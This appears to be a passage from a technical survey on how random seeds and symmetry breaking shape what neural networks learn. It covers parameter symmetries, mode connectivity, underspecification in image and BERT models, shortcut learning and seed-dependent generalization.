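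An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its policy spread out across actions. If the bonus is τ times the entropy, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). With τ = 0.2, the agent should pick the better of two actions 99.3% of the time if their rewards are 1 and 0, but only 62% of the time if they are 1 and 0.9. When rewards are nearly equal, the bonus therefore prevents early lock-in partly by keeping the agent from ever fully committing to the better action, unless the experimenter reduces the bonus later.

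Lowering the learning rate gives the agent more evidence before it commits, but learning takes longer. Lattimore (2026) proved in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that, with discrete steps, a small enough learning rate η limits the total lost reward to a bound that grows in proportion to 1/η. The safe rate depends on the gap between the best actions, which the agent does not know in advance. In majority-vote training, a lower rate would not correct a spillover that favours the wrong answer. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find the questions whose outcome is still open, and providing labels or extra exploration for those.

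## Symmetry breaking that changes the weights but not the behaviour

Many random outcomes of training don't affect what the system does, unlike an agent locking into a poor action or a language model into a wrong answer. In the modular addition network described earlier, chance determined which neuron learned each frequency, but the network would have added numbers equally well with the neurons in any order.

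### Changes that leave the output alone

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every possible input. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

A network of two ReLU neurons with input weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 and both output weights equal to 1 computes the absolute value of x. One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Swapping the neurons along with their input and output weights only reorders the sum, so the output stays the same. A layer of m neurons has m! such orderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate that a three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent copies, and note that only the seed determines which one a training run reaches.

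A second symmetry comes from the ReLU. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights by c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several more symmetries. For example, the score between two positions in an attention head depends only on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse doesn't change the score.

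Gradient descent treats these two symmetries differently. If we swap two neurons before training, the run is the same with their labels exchanged, because both follow the same update rule. Rescaling a neuron changes the run, because the gradient for its output weight is proportional to its input weights, and the gradient for its input weights is proportional to its output weight. A neuron with input weight w = 10 and output weight a = 0.1 therefore changes its output weight ten times as fast as one with w = a = 1, and its input weight a tenth as fast, although the two compute the same function.

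### Why neurons have to start out different

Deterministic gradient descent never separates identical neurons, so a layer of them could not learn the absolute value function, which needs a separate neuron for each side of zero. Random starting weights solve this problem, and the network behaves the same no matter which neuron ends up on which side.

Blumenfeld and colleagues point out that different output weights are enough to separate neurons that start with the same input weights, but the network may still end up less accurate. When they gave groups of neurons in a small digit classifier the same starting input weights, test accuracy fell as the number of distinct neurons fell, and some results suggested that the duplicates were worse than having no extra neurons. Adding a little noise to the starting weights prevented most of the loss. In their deeper network, ConstNet, where rounding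 errors alone could break the symmetry, the filters in almost every layer ended up about as correlated as when training started from random weights.

Ziyin and colleagues watched neurons separate in a network whose weights all started very close together. The loss fell quickly when pairs of neurons moved apart and stayed flat in between, as in the saddle-to-saddle pattern described earlier.

### Which head and which feature

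Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, analysed a small attention model with three heads, trained on two tasks at once. The data determine what the model learns, but its location in the network depends on chance. The inputs contain three signals, U, V and W, each either +1 or −1. Task A uses U and V as inputs, and its target is bV. Task B uses U and W, and its target is aU + cW. U is therefore useful in task B but a distraction in task A.

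The model's output is a weighted sum of the signals, where each signal's total weight is the sum of its weights in the three heads. The output and the loss depend only on these totals, not on how they are divided among the heads. The loss is lowest when the total is b for V, c for W and a/2 for U. The value for U is halfway between 0, which is best for task A, and a, which is best for task B.

A head's contribution to one total is o·v·tanh(q·k), where o, v, q and k are trainable weights. While the weights are small, this is nearly o·v·q·k, so the heads compete for each signal like tied features in the toy model with L = 4. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, from small enough random starting weights, one head ends up contributing almost the entire total for any given signal. Each of the three heads is equally likely to be that head, independently for each of the three signals, so there are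 27 equally likely assignments of signals to heads. All of them compute practically the same function.

The proof assumes noiseless data, training on the full dataset, and heads that receive the three signals already separated. In a network that constructs its own features, competition among heads might also affect which ones it constructs.

### The same function, shared or held by one neuron

Rescaling allows a stricter comparison, between networks that behave the same at both the start and the end of training. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) describes a ReLU neuron by the direction of its input weights, its coefficient q = a·|w|, and its imbalance δ = a² − |w|², where a is the output weight and |w| is the length of the input weights. The direction and the coefficient determine what the neuron computes. Rescaling changes only δ, which then stays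 constant under gradient flow.

The imbalance still affects how the neuron learns. For a given error, the coefficient changes at a rate proportional to √(δ² + 4q²), and the direction turns at a rate proportional to a/|w|. Reversing the sign of δ doesn't affect how fast the coefficient changes, but it greatly affects how fast the direction turns. With q = 1/8, the ratio a/|w| is about 256 for δ = 32 and 1/256 for δ = −32, so the neuron with δ = 32 turns roughly 65,000 times as fast.

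Wang trained eight neurons to imitate a single target neuron whose coefficient was 1. All eight started with the same coefficient and the same direction, 45° from the target's.

| | All eight have δ = 32 | One has δ = 32, seven have δ = −32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting coefficient of each neuron | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Final coefficient of the first neuron | 1/8 | 1 |
| Final coefficient of each other neuron | 1/8 | 0 |
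| Final function | The target | The target |

The second network shows gradient starvation between neurons competing for a single feature. The fast neuron turns towards the target and fits it, which removes the shared error before the other seven have turned noticeably. Those seven still point about 45° away from the target, so any contribution from them makes the fit worse, and their coefficients shrink to zero.

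Wang proved this result for normally distributed inputs, starting angles up to 60° and a sufficiently large imbalance. It holds for gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps. In experiments with finite samples, the designated neuron won in every run.

A further experiment, with two target features and eight neurons with different starting directions, showed that direction as well as scale affects which neurons learn the features. Wang gave a positive imbalance to two neurons, one near each target, and these two learned the targets in all 20 seeds. The same happened with a different pair that also had one neuron near each target. When both neurons with the positive imbalance started nearer the first target, they took one target each in only 15 to 17 of 20 seeds, depending on the size of the imbalance. In the other seeds, slower neurons kept part of the second feature.

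The effect needs very unequal scales, and ordinary weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially during training. Its importance in large networks is still unclear.

### Straight lines between trained networks

Because a network has so many equivalent copies, comparing two trained networks weight by weight is not very informative. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) instead measured the error along the straight line between two sets of trained weights. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning they lie in the same low-loss basin.

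Two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. If we average the absolute-value network with its swapped copy, both input weights become (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input.

To find out when a run settles in a basin, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random image alterations. They counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

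| Network | Dataset | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, copies made at the start of training ended up so far apart that the error at points between them in weight space rose to the level of random guessing. In the two CIFAR-10 networks, giving every copy a full-length training run made no difference, so the shorter time later copies had to diverge does not explain the result.

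The figures in the table use test error. With training error instead, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any point tested. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that large batches, small learning rates and the choice of optimizer can counteract the effect of data order.

The point in training at which a network's basin is settled affects pruning, in which researchers delete the smallest weights of a trained network. Frankle and colleagues reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. The pruned ResNet-20 ended 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. At a lower learning rate, where different data orders led the pruned network to the same basin, it matched the full network's accuracy. Resetting the weights to their values from slightly later in training, after the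 basin was settled, also restored full accuracy.

### Matching the neurons first

Networks with different starting weights have their neurons in different orders, so Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network to match the other before measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights. They paired neurons that responded similarly to the training data, or neurons with similar weights. Finding the best match by weights is computationally intractable in deeper networks, but an approximate method that improves the match one layer at a time took seconds. After reordering, the loss barrier disappeared for MNIST networks and for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10.

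These results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues (2021) that most networks found by stochastic gradient descent lie in a single basin once their neurons are in matching order. If so, the basins that different runs settle into early differ mostly in which neuron performs which function. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) is consistent with this. It matched the neurons of two networks at the end of training, then applied the same reordering to other copies branched off from the two runs. The reordering worked for copies branched off after about five passes through the data, which is also when copies from the same run began to stay connected.

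The evidence is weaker for narrow and very deep networks. Ainsworth and colleagues found barriers between CIFAR-10 networks of ordinary width even after reordering their units, and on ImageNet reordering removed only 67% of the barrier. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that matching improves with width and gets worse with depth. A failed match doesn't refute the conjecture, because there are too many orderings to check them all. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering connects, so the single basin must depend on how training finds solutions, not on the architecture alone. The barrier measures average error, so networks trained from different seeds may still generalize differently when the barrier between them is low.

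The conjecture was still open in 2026, though researchers had extended this work to transformers (*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, 2026). According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight-line connections typically require either a shared early stage of training or matched neurons. Curved low-loss paths exist between nearly any two solutions, so finding one is little evidence of whether training settled the same way in both runs.

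Another approach is to make every run put its features in the same neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* studies networks in which some weights are frozen at random values that are the same in every run. Freezing weights at zero removed the exact symmetry but left high barriers between the paper's image networks. Large frozen values worked better, provided the data varied in enough directions. Averaging the weights of two networks lowered accuracy by 46 points when the data had two dimensions, but by only 6 when they had 32. However, large frozen weights restrict which features a layer can learn.

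### When an invisible difference matters later

If two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, pruning or fine-tuning them in the same way gives two networks that still differ only in that order. Neuron order matters mainly when networks are compared or averaged position by position, as in model merging. Differences in how neurons share a feature can matter much more than differences in their order.

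In Wang's first network, deleting any one neuron removes an eighth of the output. In the second, deleting the one useful neuron removes the entire output, while deleting the seven unused ones changes nothing. By Wang's formulas, the useful neuron ends with an output weight of 5.66 and input weights of length 0.18, while the unused ones keep input weights of length 5.66. A pruning rule that ranked neurons by the length of their input weights would therefore delete the useful one first.

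The division of signals among attention heads has similar consequences. In the model that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, U has a head to itself in 4/9 of seeds. If a = 2, both tasks have a squared error of 1 before any head is removed. Removing U's head lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises it on task B to 4. In the remaining seeds, the head that carries U also carries V or W, so removing it also removes a useful signal.

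Nguyen and colleagues also tested three language models of about 3 billion parameters on four tasks. Removing at most three heads, chosen using separate examples, improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where one model's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They acknowledge that these gains may have causes other than the mechanism in the small model.

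The two networks can also differ in what they learn later. Suppose that after training, Wang's target gains a second feature in the direction where all the neurons started. In the second network, the seven unused neurons still point almost exactly that way, and they can learn the new feature by regaining their output weights. In the first, all eight neurons are identical, so deterministic gradient descent keeps them working as one neuron, which cannot represent two features in different directions. The first network fit the old target just as well as the second, but it cannot fit the new one until dropout, rounding errors or some other disturbance separates its neurons.

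## Symmetry breaking that changes behaviour on new inputs

Two networks can give the same outputs on all their training data but different outputs on new inputs. In the toy model, the fits (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in this way when feature 2 is reversed. If the seed determines which fit a run reaches, it also determines the trained network's outputs on those new inputs.

To show this in a real network, an experimenter trains it from many seeds, checks that the runs score about equally on new examples from the training distribution, and then tests them on inputs where the competing features predict different answers. If the runs disagree on those inputs by more than sampling error would produce, the seed has affected how the network behaves on them.

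### Ruling out sampling error

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same in-distribution performance. They look for three signs that differences between these models on a harder test are genuine: results vary much more between runs on the harder test than on the in-distribution test, in-distribution accuracy does not predict accuracy on the harder test, and the models differ systematically rather than through scattered errors.

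Chance errors on individual images can make equally good training runs score differently on a test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test images. Jordan then split the test images in half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

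Suppose a share e of runs gets a particular image wrong, and errors on different images are independent. With n test images, the variance of test accuracy across runs is then the sum of e(1 − e) over all images, divided by n². For the fully trained networks this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess gives an estimate of how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of test images:

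true variance = n/(n − 1) · (observed variance − variance from independent errors)

The corresponding true standard deviation is 0.033 points for networks trained for 64 passes through the data, compared with 0.52 points for networks trained for 4 passes, so some real differences between seeds disappear with further training.

Networks differ more in accuracy when the test distribution changes. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary validation images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Two networks with equal accuracy may still use different features, as in the theory of image classes with two views.

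### Image classifiers on altered images

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights, which means they continued its training on data for a particular task. The BiT runs differed in their seeds and in how they drew the new starting weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

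| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 runs varied more than randomly scattered errors would explain (p = 0.002), but on ordinary images they did not (p = 0.20), which agrees with Jordan's result.

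Checking for sampling error matters more when the test groups are small. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy on two skin types than overall. Shuffling the skin-type labels showed that sampling error could easily explain the variation for one of them (p = 0.29) but was a less likely explanation for the other (p = 0.03).

These tests show that the seed affects robustness, but they don't identify the features responsible. Pixelation damages many features at once, so a low score could mean that a network relied on fine detail or that it handles every kind of damage badly. Language tasks allow more precise tests because an experimenter can write sentences for which two known rules give opposite answers.

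### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

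In the training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. A network can therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their arrangement. McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on sentence pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

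| Test | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test sentences | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase added | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause added | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On swapped sentences, most runs apparently relied on word order to some degree, and the seed affected how much. The mean score was 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. Sampling error can't explain that spread, because independent errors on as few as 100 sentences would give a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The runs also don't seem to have split between two complete rules, since scores of only 0% or 100% with the same mean would give a standard deviation of 39 points.

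Almost every run followed the shortcut on passive sentences, so this failure hardly depended on the seed, while another failure in the same 100 runs depended on it heavily.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss along straight lines between the weights of these 100 models and grouped the models that had no large barriers between them. Twelve models formed a separate cluster, which averaged 9.6% on the pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, compared with 30.1% for the other 88.

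The models in the larger cluster also used a shortcut: they tended to accept any complete clause of the first sentence as true, so from "if the artist slept, the actor ran" they might conclude that the artist slept. This requires some ability to recognize clauses, which the smaller cluster seemed to lack. Neither cluster had learned the intended rule, and both did worse than guessing on the word-overlap pairs.

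The clusters also differed on the ordinary test, averaging 84.4% and 83.9%. That gap is small, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, scores on the ordinary test predicted cluster membership better than scores on the specially designed test. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that, at least on this task, the shortcuts researchers have named may not be what distinguishes the clusters.

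### What pretraining contributes

All of these models started from one pretrained BERT, so a failure they share could come from that starting point rather than from the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer and with a slightly different objective, formed no clear clusters after fine-tuning and did better on the word-overlap test. Fine-tuning runs that start from BERT therefore seem able to reach either of these two strategies, while runs that start from RoBERTa mostly reach the same one.

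D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, pretraining a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuning each copy with 20 different seeds. On a task that involved deciding which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The researchers measured this by correlating each model's gender associations with the actual percentage of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on this task and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a sentence-similarity task. On both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of this correlation.

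D'Amour and colleagues compared the variance between pretrained copies with the variance among fine-tuning runs from the same copy. Their ratios imply that the pretraining seed accounts for roughly 26% of the variance in stereotype use on the pronoun task and 30% on the similarity task. The share is about 16% for the word-overlap shortcut and related ones, and it can exceed 50% for robustness to spelling errors. These shares are rough because there were only five pretrained copies, but a study that varies only the fine-tuning seed would still miss part of the variation.

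### Two rules for forming a question

*Sometimes I am a Tree* studies small transformers trained from scratch, which removes the influence of pretraining. The main task is to turn a statement into a question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which English uses, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the right question for "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", and both fit every training question.

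The two rules produce different questions from "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule moves "does", whereas the linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule would score 100% on such sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule would score 0%. Both would score 100% on the ordinary test, as every run in the experiment did.

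The training data also included statements that the network only had to copy, and these determined which rule it favoured. In some, an extra clause came at the end, so each verb stayed close to its subject. In others, called centre-embedded sentences, a clause separated the subject from its verb. To predict the verb in these sentences, the network has to keep track of which noun belongs to which clause. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

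Mixing the two kinds of statement made more runs unstable. In these runs, accuracy on the unambiguous questions rose and fell throughout training, although training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. The researchers measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that alternated between 20% and 80% at successive checkpoints would score 0.6, while one that switched once from 0% to 100% during the 300,000 steps would score about 0.007.

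When 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule and 90% the hierarchical one, the runs that settled formed the two clusters mentioned earlier, near 0% and near 100%. The clusters are clear only after excluding the runs that were still oscillating. A final score of 50% in an oscillating run may depend more on when training stopped than on which rule the network had learned.

Whether a run settled also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks memorized how to handle the structures they had seen and did not generalize to others. With 5 to 20, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule when the statements favoured it. The same three patterns appeared with data that favoured the linear rule.

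The researchers' explanation is that a moderate variety of structures is too great to memorize but too small to teach a general rule. This fits the results, but it doesn't explain why training settles on one rule with some seeds and oscillates between rules with others under the same conditions. The oscillating runs also don't fit the simple model of a near-tie, in which any small lead grows until it is irreversible. Both rules fit every training question, so the loss on the questions doesn't favour either one.

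### A shortcut that helps when it is informative

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that making a shortcut less informative made some small transformers less likely to learn the true rule, the opposite of what competition between the two would predict. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the percentage of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right label, then tested the networks on lists where it was always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 seeds reached 100% accuracy on this test at some point in training.

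| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

At 50% the shortcut carries no information, yet the two-layer networks did worst there. The result was similar when the shortcut was the first number instead of the largest. Another version had three classes, so chance was one third. With the first number as the shortcut, two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in 93% of seeds when the shortcut was right 15% of the time and in 90% when it was right half the time, but in none when it was right 33% of the time. How far the shortcut's accuracy was from chance therefore mattered more than whether it was usually right or wrong. The effect was much weaker in the three-class version with the largest number as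 the shortcut, where the best two-layer networks succeeded in 27% of seeds and one single-layer network in 50%.

Chou and Hoang attribute the effect to shortcut saturation. Once the network has learned the shortcut, most of the remaining error comes from the exceptions, which then push the network towards the true rule, as with the imperfect shortcuts discussed under gradient starvation. As evidence, they report that the gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times as large as that from the other examples in single-layer networks, and 17 times as large in two-layer networks with two heads.

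The ninefold ratio is weak evidence for this explanation. If each gradient is an average over its group, then wherever training has stalled, 0.9 times one gradient must cancel 0.1 times the other, so the two must point in opposite directions and differ in size by a factor of nine. The trapped single-layer networks were very close to this state, with a ratio of 8.8 and almost exactly opposite directions. A network can therefore have a large gradient from the exceptions and still stay on the shortcut indefinitely.

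Alternatively, learning the shortcut may help the network learn the true rule because both require it to tell whether a number is odd or even. In the two-layer, two-head networks, an attention head's output already correlated strongly with this property (0.80, where the maximum was 0.867) while the head was still following the shortcut. At 50%, the network has to learn the parity of a sum without this intermediate step. Training networks first on the parity of single numbers, without a shortcut, would help separate the two explanations.

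These runs also fail part of the test for a consequential difference, because accuracy on ordinary examples would reveal which networks had not learned the true rule. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, a network that relies on it entirely gets the other 10% of ordinary examples wrong, while one that has learned the true rule gets every example right. The seed determined whether a network solved the training task in the time allowed, rather than which of two equally good solutions it found.

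### Which features different seeds learn

The studies so far compare rules the experimenters chose in advance. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, instead looked for features in the networks themselves. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found the main directions in which each network's final internal layer varied across images. Directions in two networks counted as the same feature if their responses to the images were closely correlated. They recorded the results in an "interaction tensor", a three-way table whose entry for a network, feature and image is 1 if the network has learned the feature and the image contains it, and 0 otherwise.

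A few features were very common in the images, and many were rare. Features that appeared in more images were learned by more networks, and networks that shared more features tended to make more of the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues modelled this by having each network learn a random selection of features, with common ones more likely to be included. In their standard example, each class has 20 common features and 180 rare ones, and each network learns 7 of the common features and 3 of the rare ones. Two networks then share on average 2.5 of their 7 common features, but only 0.05 of their 3 rare ones.

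Jiang and colleagues found that networks were more confident on images with fewer features, perhaps because those images contained the common features that most networks learn. This differs from the theory in which each network learns one of two views of every class. In that theory, images with more features are easier because a network is more likely to know at least one of them.

Jordan's data also pose a problem for the two-view theory. If the random seed determined which of two views of a class a network learned, the network would classify two images showing only the second view either both correctly or both incorrectly. If the two views were equally likely to be learned, both images would be classified correctly in 50% of training runs, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Jordan found only five pairs of images in the CIFAR-10 test set that departed from independence by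 more than 2 percentage points. The features these networks learn may still depend on chance, but the chance differences are probably in many small features, each of which matters for a few images.

The interaction tensor provides only limited evidence about the effects of random seeds. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of 45,000 images, so some differences between the networks may come from the data rather than the seeds. A direction in the final layer also may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, and its presence doesn't show how much the output depends on it.

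### Agents whose reward fits two goals

A reward can be ambiguous in the same way as a label. If the object an agent must reach always has the same colour and shape, the agent earns full reward by seeking either one. In 2023, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to study this case. They traced the agents' preferences in ambiguous tests to the colour channel through which each agent detected the goal, and found that changing only the random seed and retraining could change the preference.

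### A lasting choice or slow learning?

When runs fall into two groups with different scores, the groups may represent two lasting outcomes, or one group may need more training to reach the same outcome as the other. *Sometimes I am a Tree* cites earlier work in which transformers switched from the linear to the hierarchical rule long after their ordinary accuracy had levelled off. Chou and Hoang trained networks for 15,000 passes through the data. Some began to improve on the difficult test after a few hundred passes, and others only after more than 10,000.

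Longer training can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose every run has the same constant chance of switching to the true rule at each step, and 23 of 30 have switched by the end. Doubling the training time should leave only one or two of the 30 unswitched, about 5%. If the remaining seven can never switch, all seven should still be unswitched after the longer training. The experimenter also has to check that runs stay switched. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time and weight decay was stronger, 21 of Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% on the difficult test, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut.

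Juneja and colleagues compared the clusters at three stages of fine-tuning on the duplicate-question task. Some models near the boundary moved from the smaller cluster to the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Some of the variation therefore came from slow learning, while the central models appear to have become fixed in their clusters.

An experimenter could separate the effects of the initial weights and the data order by training 100 networks, one for every combination of ten initializations and ten data orders. Runs with the same initial weights should agree if initialization determines which feature wins, and runs with the same data order should agree if data order does. If neither pattern appears, the outcome depends on the particular combination or on smaller disturbances such as rounding errors.

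Studies of ordinary image classifiers disagree about whether initialization or data order matters more. Jordan reviews two in which initialization had the larger effect on predictions and one in which data order had the larger effect on performance. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit of one starting weight produced as much disagreement between runs as changing everything. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on the length of training. Juneja and colleagues report a small piece of evidence from 48 language models trained to recognize grammatical sentences, which apparently differed only in data order. One ended up in a basin of its own and generalized better than the rest, so data order alone may occasionally be enough to change how a model generalizes.

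Another check is to vary the strength of one feature in small steps, as suggested for near-ties. If the seed determines which of two lasting alternatives a run adopts, the share of runs that adopt the first should follow the same S-shaped curve, and individual runs near the middle should still end at one extreme or the other. Longer training should leave the curve in place. If some runs are merely slow, longer training should increase the share that adopt the alternative that takes longer to learn. If every run's reliance instead shifts gradually from one feature to the other as the strengths change, the networks are blending the features, and the average score describes a typical run fairly well.
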